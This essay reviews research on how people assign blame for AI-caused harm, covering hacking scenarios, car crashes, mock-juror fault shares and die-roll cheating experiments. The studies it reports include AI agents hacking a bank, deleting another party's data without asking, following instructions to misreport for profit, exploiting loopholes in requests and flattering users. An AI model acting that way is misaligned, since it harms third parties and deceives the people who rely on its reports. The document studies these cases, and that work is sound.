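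In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave Henry a blame score of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. They thought this developer much better able to foresee the harm than the one that had skimped on testing (81 against 62), yet they blamed the two about equally. This agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's view that people should not escape blame by failing to find out, although the criminal user's involvement may have reduced the blame on the developer that knew.

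A final study divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a software tool, which carried it out. After the vague request, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Henry's at 28. When Henry ordered the crime, his rating was 93 and the two components' ratings were just under 50 each. The tool's higher rating after the vague request is odd if blame depends on who made the decision, because the language model had directed the tool. Carro and Lagnado point out that people also tend to blame whichever of two human culprits acted later and closer to the harm.

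Henry did the same thing in the divided version as in the original, but participants blamed him less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they see. The two researchers compare his scores in the last two studies with his 50 in the second, which is a little unfair because the second study's story included his political ambitions and the later ones did not. The first study's story also left them out, and he scored 45 there. Measured from 45, dividing the AI still lowered his blame by 17 points, but adding the developer lowered it by only 9, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Even so, jurors might blame a defendant like Henry less if his lawyer showed them the software's parts in detail.

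### What one story can support

All five studies involve the same bank and crime, and all the participants came from Britain or the United States. The vague-request story also says that the AI "took the initiative" and chose hacking "autonomously", which people would argue about in a real case. Critics objected to this kind of description after the Hugging Face break-in. Readers also had little reason to wonder whether Henry was vague on purpose, a possibility that matters more in experiments where participants delegate a task themselves.

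Carro and Lagnado found that people continued to hold humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the means. They argue that this runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, but they mistake what the idea claims. Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody might deserve the blame for what a learning machine does, and people can blame someone who does not deserve it. If anything, the public's readiness to blame somebody makes the question of who deserves blame more pressing. The results do count against a prediction that people will blame nobody.

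### The path model of blame

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed in 2014 that people assign blame by working through a series of questions. In their path model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, they consider the person's reasons, and a good reason reduces the blame. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

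Henry's vague request puts him on the unintentional path. He helped to cause the loss without meaning to, so his blame depends on whether he should and could have supervised the AI or told it to stay within the law. When he orders the hacking, he moves to the intentional path, and wanting money does not excuse him. This fits the rise in his score from 50 to 87.

The AI's scores are harder to explain with the path model. Assuming a machine can act deliberately, the AI hacks the bank deliberately in both versions, so the difference must come from its reasons. An order to hack would have to be a better reason than a request for money. That makes some sense, but an order barely reduced Henry's blame when the roles were reversed. The path model can explain the result only with the added assumption that people accept obedience as a reason more readily from a machine than from a human, which is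 roughly what Carro and Lagnado mean by autonomy.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Some earlier researchers had reported that people blame machines more than humans, while others had reported that people blame them less or about equally. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with two drivers, a main driver and a standby who could override it. Either could be a human or a machine. The study combined participants' answers about blame and about causing the death into a score out of 100. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby swerved and killed a pedestrian, participants blamed the standby heavily, whether it was a machine (84) or a human (87). When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby failed to step in,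 both were at fault. In those cases a human main driver scored 78 and the machine standby 53, while a human standby scored 73 and the machine main driver 57.

Participants blamed a machine less only when there was also a human to blame. When the car had two machines and no human, each received a blame score of about 68. The Uber crash in Arizona resembled the stories in which both drivers fail, and only the safety driver faced charges. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study, reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate.

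Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared blame for human drivers and automated cars that made the same mistakes, with only one driver per car. Each participant read several crash stories, about only human drivers or only automated cars. The automated cars received more blame overall in both studies (198 and 317 participants). The researchers had expected people to make allowances for machines in unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle, but participants did not.

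Participants thought the cars were more likely than humans to make a mistake, so the extra blame did not come from expecting the cars to drive better. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard before trusting them with the job, though they did not test this. They also concede that the differences look small on a 100-point scale.

Removing the second driver does not fully explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues also tested cars with a single driver, and a fully autonomous car and an ordinary human driver both scored 76 for failing to swerve. Awad worked on both projects, so the conflict is unlikely to come from different ideas about how to run an experiment. Franklin's participants each judged five or six crashes, which makes a small difference easier to detect. Their scores also covered the car alone, whereas Awad's combined scores for the car and its manufacturer.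 Any general tendency to blame a lone machine more is probably slight.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Some participants learned that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others that Jarvis did not. In some versions a dry season led to many people becoming ill, while in others rain removed the danger.

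Knowledge mattered far more than anything else. Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whoever did it, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that a real injury makes people look for a human who is "really" responsible, but this is untested because participants were not given such a human to rate.

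In both Carro and Lagnado's role swap and the fertiliser study, participants blamed a machine less than a human who did the same thing. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, participants blamed the AI more than Henry because it chose a crime and he did not, so that result does not contradict this finding.

The results also depend on what researchers ask. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti used stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, people thought worse of the AI's conduct but no worse of the company, programmers or users behind it. Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked who should pay, and people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. The two results are compatible because someone can think badly of an AI's conduct and still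 want its developer to pay.

### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that jurors would like to assign to it. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees and taught them a simplified legal test of fault based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

Each mock juror judged two of four stories in which somebody lost $100,000. One story closely resembles a misspecified objective. A restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who sells electronics. He gives an AI system the password and tells it, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The server is full, so the AI deletes ordering data more than a week old without asking him. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups.

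The mock jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The shares varied widely. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent in the deleted-data story because it had not checked with anyone, and another gave 2 per cent to a chatbot that leaked an unpublished novel. Nearly 40 per cent of the answers to each of these two stories gave the AI some fault, but far fewer did (16 and 10 per cent) when its output had not clearly contributed to the harm.

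The experiment also tested the path model, which was good at predicting who would get more blame but poor at predicting how much. Before dividing the fault, participants answered questions about whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so. Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to rank the three human and corporate parties. When both parties in a pair had caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares came within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs.

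### Where the machine's share goes

Participants then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100 per cent again among the victim, the deployer and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer, and relate the idea to Elish's moral crumple zone. They estimate that leakage happened between 27 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on how it is defined.

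Three participants show the difference. All started by assigning 10 per cent of the blame to the victim of the leaked novel, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

- One gave the AI's whole 15 per cent to the deployer, ending with 10, 55 and 35. Nothing leaked on either measure.
- Another scaled everyone up in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41. The victim and the user now carried more than before, so this counts as a leak on the stricter measure. But their shares relative to the deployer's had not changed, so it does not count on the looser one.
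- A third ended with 25, 30 and 45. The deployer's share had actually fallen, and this is a leak on both measures.

On the stricter measure, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) added to the blame placed on the victim, the user or both. Of these, 23 added only to the victim's share, 31 only to the user's and 17 to both. On the looser measure, 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) added to the blame placed on the victim or the user.

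The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer should absorb all of its system's fault. There are decent legal arguments for that view. Employers answer for what their employees do at work, and in *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021) a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 per cent of the fault to the employer's own 45. But a juror who keeps everyone's proportions the same has not shifted blame towards the victim in any ordinary sense, so 27 per cent is the fairer measure of that shift. Even this figure may be too high, because some of the changes may just have been second thoughts. Nobody divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, which would have shown how often that happens.

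### When a few percentage points decide the payment

In many American states, a small shift in fault can change compensation abruptly if it crosses a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tested four of these thresholds. The table applies each rule to the first and third participants' verdicts, assuming the user has no money and only the deployer can pay.

| Rule | Victim 10%, deployer 55%, user 35% | Victim 25%, deployer 30%, user 45% |
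|---|---|---|
| No threshold: each defendant pays its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |
| A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Any defendant at fault can owe everything due to the victim | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| A defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe everything due to the victim | $90,000 | $30,000 |

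Under the last rule, the third participant would give the leaked novel's author $60,000 less than the first would, even though both started with the same view of the case.

Jurors who know the rules might adjust their findings to get the result they want. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of the participants one of the four threshold rules and the rest only the ordinary rules. Everyone then divided the fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group taught only the ordinary rules. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favour.

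None of the few who crossed admitted to thinking about the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave much the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 per cent by assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the story implied this.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that states apply joint and several liability whenever people or companies deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This rule, the fourth in the table, resembles the European directive's rule for shared liability. A victim could then collect from a careless deployer even if jurors had moved the AI's share of the fault to a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The researchers take the small number of crossings as a sign that jurors would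 not invent fault to make a rich company pay.

The proposal would solve only part of the problem, because it would not help a victim who personally bears the AI's share, as happened in about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI. It could also make a deployer with 1 per cent of the fault pay the share of a user with 80 per cent, which is harsh on a small firm. The evidence about jurors is reassuring but limited, because the participants were graduates who answered alone online, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. A more direct remedy would be to add the AI's share to the deployer's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's. One participant did this unprompted, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

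### What people mean when they blame a machine

Morally condemning today's AI systems is a mistake if they are not moral agents, but participants who rate an AI's blame at 78 out of 100 might mean only that it caused the loss. As Awad and colleagues observe, people also blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. Nobody thinks these people want the fire punished.

Carro and Lagnado's figures make it unlikely that people blame an AI only as they would blame a fire, for causing the loss. When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame, so they were not treating the two words as equivalent. They seem to have excused the AI partly because it was following orders, an excuse that wouldn't apply to a fire.

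Stuart and Kneer tested in another way whether people speak figuratively when they say a robot knows something. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people meant "knew" only loosely, they should have agreed more with the statement in quotation marks or the one about information, but they didn't. However, they were just as willing to put the human employee's knowledge in quotation marks, so many of them probably ignored the punctuation.

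Blaming the machine could instead be a way of criticising its makers. Consistent with this, Awad and colleagues found that people gave similar scores to a car, its manufacturer and its programmer, and some of the mock jurors said that an AI can only do what its deployer allows. But if people blamed the AI only as a way of blaming the company, its score should have dropped sharply once Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the developer directly. It fell only from 74 to 68, a difference that could be chance. And when the mock jurors had to remove the AI's share of the blame, most of those who had blamed it did not give the whole share to the deployer.

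Some people seem to blame the machine itself. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. After everyone had experienced at least one crash, the researchers asked them about moral responsibility. People whom an AI system had limited to a single action felt less responsible for a crash than those with a choice. All the groups held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues interpret this as treating the AI as a moral agent, contrary to most philosophical theories.

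This error does not seem to depend on thinking that AI systems have feelings. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Two-thirds gave the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure, and the answers barely predicted how much fault people had assigned to the AI.

How much harm the error does depends on how the question is asked. Carro and Lagnado's participants scored each party separately, so they could give the AI 68 and still give the developer 82. Nguyen's participants had to assign shares that added up to 100, so every point they gave the AI reduced someone else's share. A judge who asks jurors for percentages cannot offer the AI as an option, so jurors who privately blame it will have to divide its share among the parties who are listed.

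## The die-roll experiments: vague goals that let a machine cheat

Henry Brown, who asked an AI to "generate money quickly", may not have thought about how it would do so, or he may have hoped it would commit a crime he preferred not to order. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed him much less when he set only the goal than when he also chose the means, so anyone who wants a dishonest result has a reason to stay vague. An objective kept vague for that reason is not a mistake, because it produces what its author wanted.

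### Rules, examples and a dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people instruct a machine when they can profit from false reports. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

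In the first study, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report them.

| Who reported the rolls | What an honest participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported every roll correctly | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Told it to report a 1 as a 1, a 2 as a 2, and so on | About 75% |
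| A program trained on examples | Chose the accurate set of example reports out of three sets | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a seven-position dial to "maximize accuracy", at the opposite end from "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 596 people could either use one of these programs or report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, and their honesty rates were very similar.

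Delegating lowered honesty by 20 percentage points even when people had to spell out each false report, which the researchers had not expected. Replacing the rules with the dial lowered it by another 60 points. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking that they ordered a lie, which is harder for someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6".

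The dial also seems to have led more people to cheat, not just given cover to those who would have cheated anyway. About 25 per cent cheated with explicit rules and 85 per cent with the dial. If everyone willing to write a dishonest rule would also have turned the dial, roughly 60 of every 85 people who cheated with the dial, or 70 per cent, would not have written the rule.

The 15 per cent figure is a little harsh, because anyone who moved the dial one position away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Some of these people may have seen their choice as a reasonable compromise, or assumed that researchers who offered a "maximize profit" setting did not mind people using it. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

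In a supplementary experiment, participants gave no instructions and chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest one if it was a machine. A person can therefore get a machine to cheat by choosing one that has reported dishonestly before.

### Human agents refused more often

Köbis and colleagues next asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was no higher for the chatbot than for the human. One participant told the agent to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*.

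Human agents followed instructions to cheat less often than language models did. The researchers offered 975 people a bonus for reporting what the instruction writers had wanted, and repeated the experiment with a tax task. Participants in the tax task earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models also followed instructions that people had written for human agents, so differences in wording did not explain the gap.

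A manager who hints at fraud normally needs an employee willing to commit it, but a machine that acts on the hint removes that need. The experiments tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident refused to join the attack.

Köbis and colleagues also tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating when given any of the three. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban appeared at the end of the user's request.

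A user who hopes the model will cheat will not add such a ban, so the company providing the model would have to add it automatically and anticipate each kind of cheating. If a company had only reminded one of those three models to be honest and the model then cheated, that reminder would have been a weak excuse.

Participants in these experiments could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, at the researchers' expense, and nobody risked a job or prosecution. Larger sums could make people greedier or more careful. Köbis and colleagues cite research linking cheating in this task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, which is some evidence that it reflects behaviour elsewhere. But that research does not show how often managers set vague targets in the hope of fraud, when they also have colleagues, auditors and lawyers to worry about.

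### Whether a machine protects its user from punishment

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way.

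Their 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was another person for some and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. If the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was wrong, the other participant got no bonus. Participants could raise or lower the pay of whoever had made this choice for them by up to €4, depending on what that person had chosen and how it turned out.

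When the answer was wrong, people who had used their own work received an average of 85 cents, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. In the group whose agent was a person, the averages were 73 cents for using their own work and 83 cents for delegating, a difference that could easily be chance. When the answer was right, delegating made no reliable difference in either group.

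This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. The result for the algorithm was barely statistically significant, and the reported tests did not directly compare delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. The average participant also gave money even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means giving more money. Above all, the failures were honest mistakes at puzzles, and people may be less forgiving of someone who used a machine to cheat.

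Participants did not clearly exploit the protection either. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a human agent, and the difference could be chance. Hüholt and Szech (2026) did find higher rates of delegation to AI in an experiment with a real donation at stake.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied advice instead. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Another 633 people could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the chooser, who lost three points for each one spent. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 if the chooser had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the chooser had ignored advice to share. Punishment did not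 depend on whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. People told a human or an AI agent how strongly to favour profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people could pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the writer's gain in the charity's favour. They flagged more often when the request was more unethical, but whether it was addressed to a person or an AI made no difference. Using a machine may therefore offer little protection once other people can see what the user asked it to do.

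### Loopholes

A mother tells her daughter, "I don't want to see anything on the floor," and the girl piles her toys on the bed. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) use this example in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* to illustrate a loophole, an act that fits the words of a request but defeats its purpose. They asked 55 adults to predict how much trouble children would get into for obeying, refusing or finding a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults predicted about 0.65 points less trouble for a loophole than for refusal, and they expected parents to find the loophole funnier. Twenty children in a pilot study also expected less trouble for a loophole than for refusal.

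Using a loophole largely loses its advantage over refusing when the act is morally wrong. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. In one harmless story, a man's housemate tells him not to bounce a ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected loopholes like this to cause 4.3 points more trouble than obeying but 1.1 points less than refusing. In one of the moral stories, a man steals a parcel from a neighbour's porch and a friend tells him to put it back. He does, then takes a different one. Participants expected loopholes like this to cause about as much trouble as refusing.

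These participants predicted how someone else would react, which is not quite the same as saying whom they would blame themselves. Parece and colleagues also describe research by Ivar Hannikainen and others in which participants blamed people who followed a law's wording but defeated its purpose, yet said that these people had not broken it. Blame and liability are similarly separate in the cases about pricing software, where customers may feel cheated by firms that have broken no rule.

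The comparison with machines is limited. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) explains that to exploit a loophole, an agent must represent its own goals, infer the other person's, recognise that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. The CoastRunners program had no information about what its trainers wanted, so it could not have deliberately misunderstood them. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues warn in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that describing AI behaviour as loophole-seeking treats the system as if it were human.

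The description fits some language models better. In the 2025 paper, models whose standing instructions conflicted with a user's ambiguous request selectively misread the request. For example, a model asked for "some" of something might supply only one. The loophole then serves whoever wrote the standing instructions, and they are a better target for blame than the model.

People who use vague goals to get a machine to cheat are exploiting ambiguity in their own request. They can claim that the machine misunderstood them, just as the girl with the toys can claim that she misunderstood her mother. Parece and colleagues' results suggest that observers will not be lenient if the outcome is clearly wrong, but their studies tested only people who received requests, not people who made them.

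### Telling deliberate vagueness from carelessness

Someone who keeps a goal vague because they want the machine to cheat deserves about as much blame as someone who orders it to cheat. Both want the same result and act to get it, and the main difference is that the first can deny it more easily. Someone who leaves a goal vague through carelessness is to blame only for failing to foresee or prevent the harm. Many people will fall in between, suspecting that the machine might cheat but preferring not to ask, which is close to the wilful blindness that courts sometimes treat as knowledge.

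In the die-roll task, the machine could raise the profit only by reporting falsely, because the rolls were fixed. Turning the dial towards profit therefore amounted to ordering false reports, as anyone who thought about it could see. Henry's request for money could have been met lawfully in many ways, so it is much weaker evidence of what he wanted.

The wording of an instruction doesn't reliably show what its writer expected. Köbis and colleagues asked people who had written die-roll instructions which numbers they had meant the agent to report. By their answers, 25 per cent of the instructions were dishonest, but independent readers judged 40 per cent to be. Either some writers understated their intentions or the readers were too suspicious. A company's drafts and test results would be better evidence, especially if they showed that someone had deleted a phrase such as "within the law"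 or had approved the system after seeing it cheat in testing. Companies could also record, before launching a system, how they expect it to reach its target.

How people respond after learning of the cheating is also evidence of whether they intended it. Someone who set the goal carelessly has a reason to correct it, while someone who wanted the cheating has a reason to leave it alone. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days, which points to carelessness. Keeping the profits is weaker evidence of a plan, because people may also keep a windfall they never expected. Maxime Boonen reported the strange cryptocurrency trades the next morning, yet his company sued to keep the proceeds.

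The designer of the controls can share the blame. Köbis and colleagues advise against controls that make it easy for users to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A developer that sells a pricing or sales agent with a dial marked "profit", and no way to rule out dishonest methods, makes cheating easier for customers who would never have written a rule telling the agent to cheat.
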